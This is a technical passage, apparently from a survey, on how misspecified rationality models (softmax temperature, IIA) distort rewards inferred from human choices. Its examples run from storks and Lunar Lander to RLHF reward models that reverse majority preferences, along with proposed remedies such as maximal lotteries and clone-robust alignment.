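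Hong and colleagues show that someone could construct a similar case for any set of recorded choices if the actions are continuous. They consider it unlikely in practice because the quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. They then prove that errors stay under control if the logarithm of every choice probability, viewed as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c. Both the person's policy and the observer's model must satisfy this condition. Then, on average,

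squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence of the person's policy from the model

For a softmax choice between two actions with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70/30 and 0.01 at 99/1. An error in the recorded probabilities therefore changes the inferred utility gap less at 70/30. Misreading 70% as 77% raises the gap by 0.36, while misreading 99% as 99.9%, an error of about the same size in KL divergence, raises it by 2.3.

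The condition can fail in simple problems. In one small grid, going up is the best move if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up may therefore value that reward at 1 or at 9, and a slight change in the model could switch the estimate between the two.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the observer's model got closer to the imitated behaviour.

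These results are consistent with the pessimistic ones. Hong and colleagues assume that the right model and the data determine a unique reward, which rules out the potentials that caused problems in the two towns. Each of their tests also had only one unknown number. Their guarantee can also be weak. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their bound allows a KL divergence of up to 4.4, while the divergence between a 70/30 policy and a 50/50 policy is 0.08.

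Some of their simulated people had false beliefs, which can look like different goals. Suppose a safe option is worth 1, and a risky one leads to a goal with probability 0.7. A person who values the goal at 1.2 and thinks success is certain prefers the risky option by 0.2. An observer who assumes the person knows the true odds solves 0.7 × goal − 1 = 0.2 and infers that the goal is worth 1.71 to them. The person's choices fit both explanations equally well. But if the observer warned the person about the odds, the person would switch to the safe option, because the risky one is worth only 0.84 to them at the true odds.

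### One β for everyone

Setting β wrongly for a single softmax agent changes the size of the inferred utilities but not their order. This is harmless when choosing between A and B for that agent, but not when comparing agents. Suppose one person takes A 70% of the time with a β of 4.2 per dollar, so A is worth 20 cents more to them. Another takes B 70% of the time with a β of 0.42 per dollar, so B is worth $2 more to them. An observer who uses the same β for both concludes that their preferences cancel, but if both must receive the same option, B is better by $1.80 in total.

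Fixing β causes larger errors when softmax is also the wrong model. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared an observer who knew each person's bias with one who always assumed softmax with β = 10. Wrongly assuming softmax impaired inference much more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom, and a person who looks at most four steps ahead can see only the bottom one. When the person goes there, the softmax observer concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, even though the person never considered the top one.

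Assuming the same β for many agents can also make identical preferences look different. Suppose two storks both value flying south by 1 more than staying, but their inverse temperatures are 3 and 0.3. They fly south 95% and 57% of the time. An observer who sets β to 1 for both would infer value gaps of 3 and 0.3, as if the first stork cared ten times as much.

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) addresses this by estimating several reward functions and several temperatures (1/β) together. Any reward can be paired with any temperature, and the observer doesn't need to know in advance which group produced each path. In simulations, this recovered rewards and classified paths better than giving every group the same temperature. For 140 yearly migrations by 79 white storks, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured four rewards and three temperatures.

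The method still has to fix the scale of each reward, so it can't distinguish a bird that cares half as much about everything from one that is twice as erratic. A high temperature may also partly reflect exploration rather than error. Among storks with the same inferred reward, those with higher temperatures tended to be further ahead on the migration route. Zhu and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings that the birds in front explore for rising air and the others follow them.

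*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not use softmax. The observer sets only an upper limit on the expected reward each demonstrator gives up, and keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. Suppose there is one state and the rewards of actions A and B add up to 1. A demonstrator who takes A 70% of the time and B 30% loses, on average, 30% of the difference between the two rewards if A is better, and 70% of it if B is better. If the loss is at most 0.1, then A is better by at most 0.33 or B is better by at most 0.14. Adding a second demonstrator, who takes A 90% of the time and loses at most 0.05, reduces B's maximum advantage to 0.06.

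This reasoning holds whether the demonstrators are exploring, hedging or making mistakes, as long as the stated limits are true. If A were better by 0.5, the first demonstrator would be losing 0.15, so the stated limit of 0.1 would exclude the true reward. The method also leaves a range of answers, and in the example the observer still doesn't know which action is better.

The alternative is to convert each demonstrator's stated limit into a fixed β and use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues prove that this approach can leave a constant error even when the data are good enough for their own method's error to approach zero. One reason is that the approach tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

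### Ten versions of one answer

Softmax assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and this matters a great deal for language models because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In Pitis's example of ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another, all equally valuable, softmax puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases. An observer who grouped the responses by meaning and then applied softmax would wrongly conclude that the paraphrased answer was better by ln(10)/β ≈ 2.3/β.

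Inferring rewards from people's choices can produce the opposite error. Suppose people choose among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. Half prefer each answer, and those who prefer the paraphrased one pick a version at random. Each paraphrase then gets 5% of the choices, and the other response gets 50%. Under a softmax model with β = 1, the inferred reward is 2.3 higher for the single response than for any paraphrase, though the two answers are equally popular.

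*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can reverse a majority preference in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. If people choose between one response of each kind, the reward model learns the right order. If they choose among two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular responses get 30% of the choices each and the other gets 40%, so the reward model scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

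More generally, suppose each menu has n responses and a share z of all the sampled responses are of the popular kind. In the simple model that Xu and colleagues analyse, training favours the wrong kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

(z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ)

For pairs, the threshold is always one half, so the majority wins. With four responses per menu, if the majority's preferred kind makes up 80% of responses (z = 0.8), the threshold is 0.66, so a 60% majority loses. For very long menus, the threshold approaches z. If people are split 70/30, the majority's preferred kind then loses whenever it makes up more than 70% of the responses. A language model that already produces mostly good answers can therefore generate data that train the reward model to prefer bad ones.

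Xu and colleagues also tested this with responses to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4's responses were more informative than GPT-3.5's, and simulated annotators preferred them about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When each training menu had one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, accuracy fell below 50%. As before, three responses that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that goes to the single GPT-3.5 response. The test used only one question, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators.

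Standard RLHF largely avoids this failure because it compares responses in pairs, but some other training methods don't. One is inclusive learning, which treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward and aims to reflect the range of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer an answer with 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer one with 100, each wording of the first becomes 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first answer's total probability is then 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. Xu and colleagues suggest that such methods would favour long answers, since there are more ways to write them.

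Later work found that comparing answers in pairs doesn't remove the problem when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. B beats R by 60 to 40, so a reward model trained only on comparisons between B and R gives B the higher reward. If the training data also includes comparisons with G, and every pair appears equally often, R gets the highest reward because it has the most wins overall. It wins all of its comparisons with G, while B wins only 60% of its own. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a reversal of this kind in simulations, where adding a third answer moved almost all of the trained policy's probability from the majority's choice to its rival.

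The paper's alternative is the maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other answer beats by majority vote on average. It is an equilibrium strategy for a game in which two players each name an answer and the more popular one wins. In the example, B beats both other answers, so the lottery always picks B whether or not G is available. The lottery's probabilities also stayed the same in the paper's simulations when the third answer was added.

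*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires that adding approximate clones of a response have little effect on the result. It counts two responses as approximate clones if they are close on some measure of similarity and every annotator values them about equally. Meeting this requirement would reduce the need to check every new response against an existing dataset. It wouldn't by itself prevent the reversal between B and R, because G isn't a copy of either. The nested logit model, which groups similar options, might also handle duplicates, but Pitis describes its use in RLHF as an open direction.
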